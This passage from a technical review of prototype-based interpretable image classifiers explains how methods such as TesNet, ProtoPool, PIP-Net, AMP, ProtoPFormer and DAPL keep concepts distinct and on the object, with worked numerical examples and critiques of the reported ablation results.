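The rows of the matrix B are the ten vectors of a class, so B·Bᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The loss is the sum of the squared entries of B·Bᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. Each pair appears twice, so two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the loss, and ten identical vectors add 90.

This penalty has a weight of only 0.0001 in the total loss. One pair of identical vectors therefore adds 0.0002 to the loss, about as much as the loss would fall if the predicted probability of the correct species rose from 90.00% to 90.02% in every photograph.

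TesNet's vectors nevertheless end up almost at right angles. They start with random entries between 0 and 1, which gives a typical pair a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so the separation must happen during training. But in the paper's supplement, Wang and colleagues show that the vectors are already highly uncorrelated without the penalty, and that adding it only separates them further. Much of the separation seems to come from TesNet's other changes to ProtoPNet, perhaps the new similarity measure.

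The penalty also has little effect on accuracy. Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from a different loss, which pushes the vectors of different classes apart. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Wang and colleagues added the two losses one after the other on six backbones.

| Added loss | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Right angles within a class | −1.3 to +0.7 | −1.0 to +0.6 |
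| Separation between classes | +0.7 to +2.4 | +0.1 to +2.2 |

A later training step can undo the right angles between concept vectors. TesNet replaces each vector with the training patch of its class that has the largest dot product with it, so that each concept has a picture. Suppose training produces the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the class has three patches: (3, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The patch (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 with both vectors, while the other patches reach at most 2. Both vectors become (3, 3), so two concepts that were at right angles are now identical.

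Real vectors have 64 or 128 entries, and there are thousands of patches to choose from, so exact duplicates should be much rarer than in this example. The angles are still worth measuring again after the replacement. The replacement may be one reason TesNet's heatmaps still overlapped in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

### ProtoPool's shared prototypes

ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes from different species only after training. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, in which all species share one pool of prototypes from the start. ProtoPool has 202 prototypes for the 200 species in CUB. Each species has up to ten slots, and training determines which prototype fills each slot. If every species used ten different prototypes, about ten species would share each prototype on average.

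During training, a slot is a list of probabilities over the whole pool. All of them start at about 0.005, and one should end up close to 1. The method that achieves this, called Gumbel-Softmax, computes the probability of prototype i as

yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ) / τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ) / τ)

Here qᵢ is a learned preference and ηᵢ is random noise, which varies the prototypes a slot uses early in training. Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the probability on fewer prototypes. Without noise, preferences of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1, but 0.993, 0.007 and nearly 0 at τ = 0.2. For testing, the network sets probabilities above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

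ProtoPool uses a loss to discourage slots in the same class from choosing the same prototype. The loss is the sum of the cosine similarities between the probability lists of all pairs of slots in a class. Two slots that both have the list (1, 0, 0) add 1 to the loss, while two slots with the lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) add nothing. When the loss is zero, no prototype appears twice in a class.

This rule compares assignments, not the prototypes themselves. If two prototypes in the pool are identical vectors, a class can use both without penalty, and its explanation will show the same feature twice. The small pool makes such copies less likely but does not rule them out.

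ProtoPool also changes how a prototype scores a photograph. It uses focal similarity, which Schlinge and colleagues describe as the highest value in the activation map minus the average value. On a 7 by 7 grid, a prototype that matches one cell with a similarity of 5 and the others with 0 scores 5 − 5/49, or about 4.9. If it matches half of the cells with a similarity of 5 and the rest with 0, it scores about 2.5. The change favors narrow features over large areas of sky, but a narrow background feature such as a twig can still score highly, and so can two prototypes that match the same patch of a wing. In Schlinge and colleagues' later comparison, ProtoPool had more background activation than ProtoPNet or PIP-Net.

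With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes and 82.7% for a TesNet with 2,000 prototypes. With the same backbone, TesNet was also ahead on Stanford Cars, at 90.8% compared with ProtoPool's 89.3%. Rymarczyk and colleagues suggest that TesNet's orthogonality might be the reason, but TesNet's own experiments provide little support for that explanation, since it still reached 90.2% on cars without the orthogonality penalty.

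### PIP-Net's competition for each patch

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, makes prototypes compete at each grid cell of a photograph. Its prototypes are output channels of the backbone rather than vectors, and a softmax makes their values at each cell add up to 1. If one prototype has a value of 0.9 on a wing patch, the others share the remaining 0.1.

The softmax alone would still allow two prototypes to share the patch equally. An alignment loss discourages this. For each training photograph, the method creates two altered versions that a person would still consider similar. It then compares the lists of prototype values, z′ and z″, for the same patch in both versions:

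alignment loss = −(average over cells of log(z′ · z″))

The following table shows the loss for one patch and two prototypes when both versions give the same values.

| Values of the two prototypes | z′ · z″ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Training therefore favors one prototype per patch. However, the loss would also be zero if a single prototype claimed every patch in every photograph. A second loss prevents this by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of training photographs:

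tanh loss = −(average over prototypes of log(tanh(s) + ε))

Here s is the sum of a prototype's highest value in each photograph of the batch, and ε is a small constant. A prototype with s = 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss before averaging, while one with s = 3 adds only 0.005. Appearing more often than that hardly lowers the loss, so a prototype for a rare marking adds about as little as one for the sky.

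Prototypes compete only within a single cell. Neighboring cells on PIP-Net's usual fine grid are only about eight pixels apart, so two prototypes can occupy adjacent cells on the same wing bar without competing. The prototype values also have to add up to 1 in background cells, which encourages prototypes for the background. Nauta and colleagues mention tree leaves and human skin as possible examples.

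PIP-Net needs only an upper limit on the number of prototypes in advance. The weights that connect prototypes to classes cannot be negative, and training drives most of them to zero. The table shows the results on CUB. Purity is based on each prototype's ten best-matching test patches.

| Backbone | Prototypes available | Prototypes used | Used for the predicted species, per photograph | Accuracy | Purity |
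|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 768 | 495 | 4 | 84.3% | 93% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 731 | 5 | 82.0% | 65% |

ProtoPNet's purity was 46% with a ResNet. Changing PIP-Net's backbone therefore affected purity more than replacing ProtoPNet with PIP-Net did. Purity does not measure repetition, since two identical beak prototypes could both score 100%.

### Clustering the patches of a class

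TesNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net learn their concepts by gradient descent, with cross-entropy as one of the losses. Zhu and colleagues instead compute prototypes directly from the features of a pretrained transformer. Their method first removes the background patches, then divides the remaining patches of each class among that class's prototypes and moves each prototype towards the average of its patches.

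The division must maximize the total similarity between patches and their prototypes, with each patch belonging to exactly one prototype and all prototypes of a class receiving about the same number of patches. This is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost.

Suppose a class has two prototypes and four patches, with the following similarities:

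| Patch | Similarity to prototype 1 | Similarity to prototype 2 | Loss from moving to prototype 2 | Share for prototype 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing tip | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Wing bar | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Crown | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Bill | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 27% |

Without the equal-share rule, all four patches would go to prototype 1, for a total similarity of 2.9. With the rule, two patches have to move to prototype 2. The crown and the bill move because they lose the least similarity, and the total becomes 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.6, the highest possible for an equal division. Prototype 1 then moves towards the wing and prototype 2 towards the head, which makes the same division clearer in the next round.

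Trying every division would take too long with thousands of patches, so the method uses the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which starts from exp(similarity / 0.05) and alternately rescales the rows and columns until both constraints hold. The last column shows the resulting shares for this example. They add up to two patches for prototype 1, and giving each patch to the prototype with the larger share produces the same division.

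After this stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the prototypes and train one added transformer block to improve the features. They use cross-entropy and a patch loss that pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of its class.

### What the clustering ablation shows

Zhu and colleagues tested versions of their model on CUB with individual components removed.

| Version | Consistency (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
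|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints on the division | 4.09 | 49.47 | 9.25 |
| No removal of background patches | 28.40 | 92.69 | 64.29 |
| No training of the added block | 63.74 | 96.07 | 77.96 |
| Training without the patch loss | 55.61 | 80.41 | 90.78 |
| Full model | 66.4 | 96.74 | 91.02 |

Without the constraints, the model is nearly useless as a classifier, although it still exceeds the 0.5% accuracy expected from guessing among 200 species. The experiment removes both constraints at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the equal shares.

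Equal shares also explain why removing the background matters so much. If 60% of the patches show background, they fill the shares of three out of five prototypes.

Comparing the third and fourth versions is the most informative way to see what causes repetition. Training the block with cross-entropy alone raised accuracy by almost 13 points but lowered Distinctiveness from 96.07% to 80.41%. With five prototypes, this means overlap rose from about 0.4 to 2.0 fully coinciding pairs per photograph. The prototypes were frozen, so the change must have come from the features. Cross-entropy can therefore cause repetition even when the concept vectors are fixed. This supports a mild version of the neural-collapse argument, in which training reduces the differences between parts without erasing them.

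### Do equal shares suit unequal parts?

A bird's wing covers many more patches than its bill. Suppose a class has 100 foreground patches: 40 on the wings, 30 on the body, 15 on the head, 10 on the tail and 5 on the legs. If five prototypes receive 20 patches each, the wings fill two of them, and the body fills one and half of another. The head's prototype needs five more patches from elsewhere, perhaps the legs, and the tail may have to share a prototype with the rest of the body.

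Equal shares therefore guarantee that prototypes represent different groups of patches, but not different parts. Two wing prototypes may be useful if one marks the wing tip and the other the wing bar. A prototype that combines the head and legs is harder to justify, because an average of the two may resemble neither. By the consistency score, about a third of the full model's prototypes failed to mark the same part reliably, and some of these may be such mixtures. But a prototype can also fail because its part is often hidden, so the score does not measure how common mixtures are.

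The shares apply to all patches of a class in a batch, not to each photograph, so one bird with a hidden tail causes no problem as long as other photographs in the batch show the tail. A more flexible rule could guarantee each prototype a minimum share, such as 5% of the patches, and let the remaining patches go to any prototype. This would still prevent empty prototypes while allowing small parts to have their own prototypes.

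### Adaptive Manifold Prototypes

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* returns to vectors at right angles but makes this a hard constraint. Its model, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), stores the concept vectors of each class as the columns of a matrix U and requires

UᵀU = I

at every step of training. Each vector then has a length of 1 and is at right angles to the others, which makes duplicates impossible. Vectors that meet this condition are called orthonormal.

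An ordinary training update would break the condition, so AMP corrects each update. Suppose the first vector is (1, 0) and an update moves the second to (0.6, 0.8). AMP subtracts the part that points along the first vector, 0.6 × (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8), then rescales the result to length 1, which gives (0, 1). In practice, AMP also removes most of the conflict before the update.

The score of a class is

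score = Σₖ σₖ · max over cells of (uₖ · f)²

where uₖ is a concept vector, f is the feature vector of a cell, and σₖ is a learned weight that cannot be negative. AMP finds a training patch to illustrate each concept but does not replace the vector with it, so the right angles survive, unlike in TesNet.

### How AMP chooses the number of concepts

Each class starts with ten concept vectors. After every update, AMP subtracts a small amount from each weight σₖ and sets the weight to zero if it would become negative. A concept with a weight of zero no longer affects the score or appears in the explanation. Most CUB photographs end up with three active concepts and most car photographs with four.

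At the reported learning rate and penalty strength, the subtractions would lower a weight by only about 0.001 over the roughly 18,800 updates in training (100 passes through CUB's 5,994 training photographs in batches of 32). Unless the weights start very small or have their own, faster learning rate, the classification loss must cause most of the pruning. The number of active concepts would then mainly reflect how many are needed to tell the classes apart.

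### Separating AMP's heatmaps

Making the concept vectors orthogonal does not determine their directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthonormal, but so are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). For a wing patch with the features (1, 0), the squared dot products add up to 1 with either pair, but the first pair assigns the wing to one concept and the second divides it equally between two. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* argues that classification alone is therefore not enough to find meaningful concepts.

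The problem is smaller than this suggests because the score uses a separate maximum for each concept. Suppose the photograph also has a head patch with the features (0, 1), and both weights are 1. The first pair scores 1 for the wing and 1 for the head, for a total of 2, while the second pair scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Training for the correct class would therefore favor the first pair, which has one concept for each part.

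AMP adds two penalties to separate the concepts further. It first converts each concept's heatmap into shares that add up to 1. The entropy penalty is high when these shares are spread out. For four cells, it is 1.39 if they all have equal shares and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. The overlap penalty is the average cosine similarity between the heatmaps of the active concepts:

overlap = average over pairs of (Pⱼ · Pₖ) / (‖Pⱼ‖ · ‖Pₖ‖)

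Two identical heatmaps have an overlap of 1. The heatmaps (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which peak in different cells, have an overlap of 0.31.

Unlike TesNet's penalty, this one acts directly on where the concepts respond. But it is a soft constraint with a weight of 0.01, so cross-entropy can override it, which is the paper's own objection to soft penalties. AMP guarantees that the vectors differ, but it does not guarantee that the marked regions differ.

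### AMP's results

With a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, AMP reached 88.4% accuracy on CUB. The best other interpretable model in the comparison reached 86.6%, and TesNet reached 86.2%. The table shows the results when the researchers removed one component at a time. The last column is the average activation outside the bird as a percentage of the average inside it.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Activation outside vs. inside (%) |
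|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 88.4 | 76.8 | 28.1 |
| Without orthonormal vectors | 85.2 | 65.0 | 36.5 |
| Without learned weights σₖ | 87.9 | 75.8 | 28.9 |
| Without entropy penalty | 87.0 | 73.2 | 30.4 |
| Without overlap penalty | 88.1 | 74.6 | 29.1 |

The orthonormal vectors matter most for these scores. But the constraint fixes both the angles between vectors and their lengths, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Testing vectors of length 1 with unconstrained angles would show how much the right angles contribute.

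None of the paper's four automatic interpretability measures directly measures overlap between concepts. The four are consistency, activation outside the bird, stability under noise, and how quickly the class score falls as the most important pixels are removed. Ten identical beak concepts could do well on the first three, and the repetition would not in itself worsen the fourth. The rise in consistency from 65.0% to 76.8% is therefore evidence that each concept stays on the same part across photographs, but not that different concepts mark different parts. For the same reason, the small effect of removing the overlap penalty is little evidence of whether the penalty works.

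The paper also crops all photographs to the object's bounding box, so its results may not hold for full photographs.

The evidence about overlap comes from 50 people who rated how distinct the marked regions were and preferred AMP to ProtoPNet and TesNet. They also rated whether the explanation showed enough to recognize the object and whether it avoided unnecessary parts. But three concepts form only three pairs that could overlap, while ten form 45, so a study would have to show the same number of concepts for each model to test whether keeping the concept vectors at right angles helped.

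### Independent vectors in a forgery detector

The forged-face detector in *Beyond Shortcut Learning* shows how far a soft penalty can separate vectors. Its prototypes work inside the backbone during training, where they should capture different traces of manipulation. The orthogonality loss is

(D / K²) · sum over all i ≠ j of cos²(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where K is the number of prototypes and D is the length of each vector. With 128 prototypes of length 1,024, one identical pair adds 0.125 to the loss at full weight, about 600 times as much as in TesNet. This may help explain why the average cosine similarity is almost zero.

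A second loss encourages the detector to use all its prototypes. Each image patch's weights across the prototypes sum to 1. The paper reports that average usage was equivalent to using about 126 of the 128 prototypes equally. The effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the patches' weights vary in, was 95 in one set and 104 in the other, out of a possible 127.

Neither measure shows that the prototypes respond in different places. Suppose every patch gives each prototype a weight of almost exactly 1/128, with tiny random differences. Every prototype would then respond almost equally to the whole face. Average usage would still be perfectly even, and the effective rank could be close to its maximum because its calculation ignores the size of the differences.

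The spatial evidence consists of heatmaps for eight selected prototypes out of 128. Some focus on the eyes or mouth and others on the edges of a manipulated area, which is encouraging. Calculating the overlap for all 8,128 pairs on a sample of test faces would show whether the full set is as varied, without any new training.

The penalty may be worthwhile even if the regions overlap, because adding it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on four tests with unfamiliar forgeries. But the paper acknowledges that the prototypes may not correspond to manipulation traces that a person could interpret.

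### Choosing a method

The best first step is to find out which kind of repetition an ordinary model has. If many of its vectors are duplicates, an orthogonality constraint addresses the problem directly. If the vectors differ but the heatmaps coincide, the method has to act on patches or heatmaps, as PIP-Net, the clustering method and AMP's overlap penalty do. If hundreds of classes each have their own copy of a common feature, a shared pool makes the model smaller, although it may also contain more background prototypes.

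Clustering also depends on a backbone whose pretrained features already distinguish the parts of an object, and on a reliable way to remove the background. PIP-Net is an alternative when such features are not available, because it adapts the backbone while learning its prototypes.

Published results do not show which method produces the least overlap. Zhu and colleagues compared their clustering with TesNet and ProtoPool but not with PIP-Net or AMP, and the AMP paper did not measure overlap automatically. A fair comparison would use the same backbone, uncropped photographs and the same number of concepts per explanation.

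### Choosing the number of concepts

For bird species, three to five concepts per class seem to be enough for good accuracy. PIP-Net used four or five for the predicted species and AMP about three, although both could have used more. Zhu and colleagues trained their model with three and five prototypes per class on three backbones:

| Backbone | Accuracy with 3 (%) | Accuracy with 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
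| DINOv2 ViT-B | 90.37 | 90.82 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S (smaller) | 89.07 | 88.16 |
| DINO ViT-B (older) | 85.12 | 86.93 |

The two additional prototypes helped on two backbones and hurt on the third. For the forgery detector, the best number of prototypes depended on the test. On one collection of forged videos, accuracy rose from 79.1% with eight prototypes to 82.8% with 128. On forgeries made with SimSwap, a face-swapping method, accuracy was highest with 16 prototypes, at 85.0%, and fell to 81.6% with 128. The number should therefore be chosen using validation images that resemble those the model will be used on.

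When training determines the number of concepts, the network keeps those needed for classification, which may be fewer than its user needs. If the head is enough to identify a species, training may prune the wing concept, even though a bird watcher would want to check the wing too. In that case, it makes sense to require a minimum number of concepts or accept slightly lower accuracy for better coverage of the bird.

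A practical way to choose the number of concepts per class is to train the model with three, five and ten, and count the overlapping pairs in each photograph rather than average over all pairs. If most of the added concepts overlap with existing ones, the smaller model is better. The test should also differ from the training objective, so it is better to judge a model trained with an orthogonality constraint by its heatmaps.

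## Training concepts to stay on the object

A model can learn distinct concepts and still place several of them on the background, as ProtoPool does. It needs more information to learn where the bird is, and methods differ mainly in how much of that information people must supply. Some use only the species labels and an assumption about what background looks like. Others need a foreground mask for every training photograph or the positions of individual parts.

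### ProtoPFormer's selection of patches

The background problem was severe when ProtoPNet used a vision transformer as its backbone. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, found that its prototypes often responded to the background and marked only scattered fragments of the bird. Accuracy did not reveal this. With a small transformer and uncropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet reached 81.4%, compared with 80.6% for the same transformer without prototypes.

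The transformer may not be the only cause of the scattered heatmaps. For this comparison, Xue and colleagues removed ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses and its projection step, because the network was more accurate without them. The cluster loss normally pulls prototypes towards actual patches, so removing it could also have contributed.

ProtoPFormer, like Zhu and colleagues' clustering method, begins by discarding patches that probably show background. A transformer has one feature vector per patch, plus a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all patches. Attention weights determine how much information passes between these vectors in each layer. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers to estimate each patch's influence on the class token. For example, if the class token gets 20% of its information from a wing patch, and that patch got half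 of its information from the head in an earlier layer, the head's estimated contribution through this route is 10%.

On CUB, ProtoPFormer keeps the 81 most influential of each photograph's 196 patches, regardless of the bird's size, and hides the rest from the last layer and the prototypes. A bird that fills 20% of the photograph covers about 39 patches, so at least 42 of the 81 must show background. A bird that fills 60% covers about 118 patches and loses at least 37. Rollout also selects patches that influenced the class token, whether or not they show the bird. If the class token relied on open water, the water would count as foreground.

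ProtoPFormer then uses a loss to concentrate each prototype's activation and separate it from the others. It calculates the center of each heatmap as a weighted average of patch positions and penalizes activation that spreads far from it. For each pair of prototypes of the same species, it also adds

max(2 − (distance between centers)², 0)

If the distance is measured in patches, two centers one patch apart add 1 to the loss, and centers more than about 1.4 patches (23 pixels) apart add nothing. At 1.4 patches, the 56-pixel boxes of the Distinctiveness score would still have an IoU of about 0.42, so the loss prevents exact repetition but allows a lot of overlap.

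The background can still influence the decision in two ways. First, ProtoPFormer compares a second set of prototypes with the class token, which has collected information from every patch in the earlier layers. Second, the remaining bird patches have exchanged information with the background patches before the last layer hides them.

ProtoPFormer reached 82.3% accuracy with the small transformer, and this hardly changed when Xue and colleagues varied the number of patches kept from 64 to 144. Their evidence that the prototypes stay on the bird consists of example heatmaps, which look much better than those of the other networks, but they did not compare the heatmaps with CUB's foreground masks. Even a close match would not show that the evidence came from the bird, because of the leakage that Aniraj and colleagues later measured in transformers.

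### PDiscoFormer's background map

A part discovery model can give the background its own map. In *PDiscoFormer*, the values of this map and the part maps add up to 1 at each patch, so a patch that belongs fully to the background cannot also belong to a part. The model uses only the part maps to calculate species scores.

Training still has to make the extra map cover the background. PDiscoFormer assumes that every photograph contains some background and that it is more likely near the border. It multiplies the background map by a weight that is 0 in the center of the photograph, 0.5 in the middle of each edge and 1 in the corners. It then takes the largest product and adds its negative logarithm to the loss. A background value of 0.9 therefore adds 0.11 to the loss if it is in a corner and 0.80 if it is in the middle of an edge. The assumption would fail for a close-up of a flower that fills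 the frame.

Without this loss, the model treated the background as one of the object's parts. On CUB with 16 parts, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.6%, and the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the annotated parts, fell from 55.8 to 43.1.

Another loss, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring patches to keep each map in a few connected pieces. A block of 4 by 4 patches has 16 borders with its surroundings, whereas 16 isolated patches have 64, so the loss is four times as large when the activation is scattered. Earlier methods assumed that parts were small and compact, which suits a beak but not a snake or a branch. Without the total variation loss, stray activation appeared in the background, and the adjusted Rand index on PartImageNet fell from 59.3 to 25.4.

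Before these changes, part discovery could fail badly, as a test on flower photographs shows. The researchers combined all the part maps and measured their IoU with the flower. The table shows the results with eight parts.

| Method | Accuracy | IoU with the flower |
|---|---|---|
| PDiscoNet, convolutional backbone | 81.0% | 49.1% |
| PDiscoNet, DINOv2 backbone | 97.4% | 13.2% |
| Clustering of transformer features, without class labels | | 54.4% |
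| PDiscoFormer, DINOv2 backbone | 99.6% | 69.6% |

A better backbone raised PDiscoNet's accuracy by 16 points, but its part maps mostly missed the flower. The background patches of a transformer can hold enough information about the flower to classify it, which may be why the classification loss did not correct the maps. PDiscoFormer's losses corrected where the maps fell but did not stop information from moving between patches, so Aniraj and colleagues later added a second stage that processes each part separately.

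### PCMNet and hidden parts

PCMNet also has a background map but lets it contribute to the decision. Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patches*, built the network on PDiscoNet's part maps. For each class, PCMNet clusters the features of each part, and the center of each cluster becomes a concept, such as the square lights of a car model. It compares a new photograph's parts with these centers and calculates

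class scores = W₁ · concept similarities + W₂ · features outside the parts + constant

The features outside the parts can come from the background or from areas of the object that no part map covers. Alehdaghi and colleagues include them to preserve evidence specific to one class. However, no concept describes these features, and the penalty that limits the number of concepts applies only to W₁, so training penalizes the use of concepts but not the use of the background. A user who sees only the list of concepts cannot tell how much the features outside the parts contributed.

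To test PCMNet with parts of the object hidden, the researchers covered 10%, 20% or 30% of each photograph with a rectangle centered on each model's most active concept. At 30%, they report that PCMNet was 7.2 percentage points more accurate than ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. Much of this lead already existed on complete photographs, where PCMNet was 3 to 4 points ahead on CUB and 4 to 6 points ahead on Stanford Cars.

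The rectangles also cover different parts of the image for different models, depending on what each model's strongest concept marks. They might cover the head for one model and the water for another. The test therefore measures how well a model performs when that region is hidden, but not whether the region was on the object.

Alehdaghi and colleagues attribute the robustness to a range of complementary concepts, but another of their tests suggests that PCMNet relies heavily on one concept at a time. When they deleted the strongest concept from the calculation without changing the photograph, PCMNet lost 54.3 points on CUB, compared with 9.4 for ProtoPNet. They consider this a strength because it shows that the displayed concept matters. Both results can be true if covering a part in the photograph makes other concepts more active, since deleting a concept from the calculation cannot do that.

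### One attention head per prototype

Lin and Wright's Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning (DAPL) uses a foreground mask for each training photograph, so the location of the background doesn't have to be guessed. DAPL also changes the network's design to keep prototypes apart.

DAPL adds a self-attention layer with ten heads after a convolutional backbone. Each head produces its own version of the feature grid, with 16 numbers per cell. Each species has ten prototypes, one per head, and the network compares each prototype only with its own head's grid. Even if two of a species' prototypes were identical, they could therefore mark different places, because the network would compare them with different features.

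Two heads can still learn the same features, as Lin and Wright acknowledge, so they add a contrastive loss:

max(0, margin − similarity to the head's own prototype + similarity to another head's prototype)

With a margin of 1, a head that has a similarity of 3.0 to its own prototype and 2.5 to another head's prototype adds 0.5 to the loss. If the second similarity falls to 1.5, the head adds nothing. Coverage, which is higher when more prototypes lie on parts and more parts have a prototype, was 0.523 when this loss had a weight of 0.01, 0.600 at 0.5, and between 0.434 and 0.579 at weights of 1 or more. Lin and Wright's results suggest that DAPL needs both its architecture and an explicit penalty to achieve diversity, although they present it as using architecture instead of penalties.

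The DAPL paper also states that no earlier work explicitly addressed redundant prototypes or measured their diversity, which is incorrect. TesNet penalized similar vectors within a class in 2021, and ProtoPFormer pushed the centers of heatmaps apart in 2022. The DAPL paper cites both. Zhu and colleagues introduced the Distinctiveness score in 2025. DAPL's new element is the fixed pairing of heads and prototypes.

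The attention layer has a disadvantage for explanations. Each cell's new features are a weighted average over all cells of the grid, so a match on the wing can depend on the head or the water. Lin and Wright did not check for this by hiding pixels.

### A penalty for background activation

DAPL uses the masks mainly in a loss that penalizes each prototype for the share of its activation on the background:

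penalty = max(0, background share − threshold)

The wing prototype in the earlier example had 600 of its 1,800 units of activation on the background, a share of 0.33. Its penalty is 0.08 with a threshold of 0.25 and 0.32 with a threshold of 0.01. A prototype with a background share of 0.20 has no penalty at the 0.25 threshold. The loss averages these penalties over all prototypes and photographs.

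The masks also affect two later steps. Projection considers only patches that are more than half foreground, and pruning is meant to remove prototypes that usually mark the background. As written in the paper, the pruning rule removes prototypes with an average background share below 0.3. That would delete the prototypes that mostly mark the object, so "below" is presumably a mistake for "above".

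| Model | Accuracy on CUB | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.13% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| DAPL without masks | 81.57% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with masks | 81.69% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

The network's design accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy and Coverage, while the masks account for more than half of the gain in Diversity. Diversity is high when prototypes on the same part overlap little and every part has about the same number of them. The penalty is supposed to reduce the average background share, but Lin and Wright support this only with example heatmaps and do not report the share before and after training with masks.

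The benefit did not carry over to their second dataset, which consists of real and forged faces. Training with masks raised accuracy there from 93.25% to 93.66%, but Coverage fell from 0.567 to 0.478 and Diversity from 0.378 to 0.318. (The text of the paper gives the last figure as 0.442, which does not match its table.)

### Why a strict threshold may hurt

Lin and Wright tried several thresholds on CUB. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.25 increased accuracy from 80.79% to 82.02% and Coverage from 0.552 to 0.584. Values from 0.20 to 0.25 worked best, and values under 0.10 hurt performance. They attribute this to the loss of useful features at the edge of the bird, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

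Another possible explanation is that DAPL uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula, which gives even a poor match a small positive value. Suppose a bird covers 19 of 49 cells, and a prototype matches one bird cell with a similarity of 3.9. If the prototype is at a squared distance of 4 from every other cell, each of those cells has a similarity of 0.22. The 30 background cells then contribute 6.7 in total and the bird cells 7.9, so the background share is 46% even though the only strong match is on the bird.

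The squared distance to the other 48 cells would have to rise to about 18 to bring the share down to 25%, and to about 64 to bring it down to 10%. A strict threshold therefore forces the network to move almost all features very far from the prototype, which could harm classification even if the edge of the bird contains nothing useful.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. Excluding a band along the outline from the penalty should restore the accuracy if Lin and Wright are right, and so should counting only activation above a certain level in the penalty if the weak similarities are the cause. Repeated runs would also help, since the best and worst thresholds differ by only 1.2 points and the paper doesn't report variation between runs.

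### Labels for a few parts

A foreground mask shows where the bird is but not where its wing is. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) uses CUB's part locations to place named concepts on the right parts. Its model, PF-CBM, has a frozen DINOv3 backbone with a 32 by 32 patch grid and learns one attention map for each of 12 parts. It averages the patch features under each map to get one vector per part.

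A fixed table assigns 293 of CUB's 312 attributes to these parts, so the concept for wing color can read only the wing vector. The other 19 attributes describe the bird's size and shape and read a vector for the whole bird. The weight of a patch in a part's attention map is proportional to

exp(match with the part) · foreground value · exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The foreground value is close to 0 on the background. The distance is from the patch to the part's usual position in the photograph. σ starts at 5 patches, so the last factor is initially 0.61 at a distance of 5 patches and 0.14 at 10 patches. This factor keeps the 12 maps from all settling on the middle of the bird.

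This factor spreads the maps out but does not place them on the correct parts. An alignment loss places them there by moving the center of each map towards the annotated location. Ramachandram varied the number of training photographs with part locations and measured pointing accuracy, the share of parts for which the strongest patch lies within one patch of the annotated point. Choosing a patch at random would succeed about 0.9% of the time.

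| Photographs with part locations | Pointing accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 (0.5%) | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 (1%) | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 (5%) | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 539 (10%) | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 1,348 (25%) | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| 2,697 (50%) | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (100%) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

The first 27 photographs with part labels raise pointing accuracy by 44.8 points, and the remaining 5,367 add only 17.6. Since 27 photographs can show at most 27 of the 200 species, the model evidently applies what it learns about a part to species without part labels. When Ramachandram replaced the labels with automatically discovered parts, pointing accuracy reached at most 21.4%, partly because some of these parts were branches or fences.

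The paper's table shows a gap of 2.5 points in species accuracy between the model without any part locations and a fully supervised model. The paper's summary states that this gap is within a point, but it is that small only from 27 photographs onward.

Ramachandram describes the link between concept and part as a structural guarantee, since changing the beak vector cannot affect the wing concept. The guarantee does not extend to what each vector contains, because information about the beak can leak into the wing patches. DINOv3 had the lowest part specificity on CUB of the four backbones compared earlier.

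Another experiment suggests that when the concepts and the classifier are trained together, the concept scores carry a lot of information about the species beyond the named concepts. Ramachandram measured species accuracy of 89.0% with joint training and 77.1% with separate training, where the classifier could not influence the concepts. Randomly corrupting half of the concepts nearly destroyed the accuracy of the separately trained model but barely affected the jointly trained one.

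### Training on what happens when a part disappears

Labeled regions make it possible to train on the evidence itself. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, do this with the evidence-aligned concept bottleneck model (EA-CBM). Each concept has a map on a 16 by 16 grid, and the average of the map is the concept's score. Three losses use the labeled regions:

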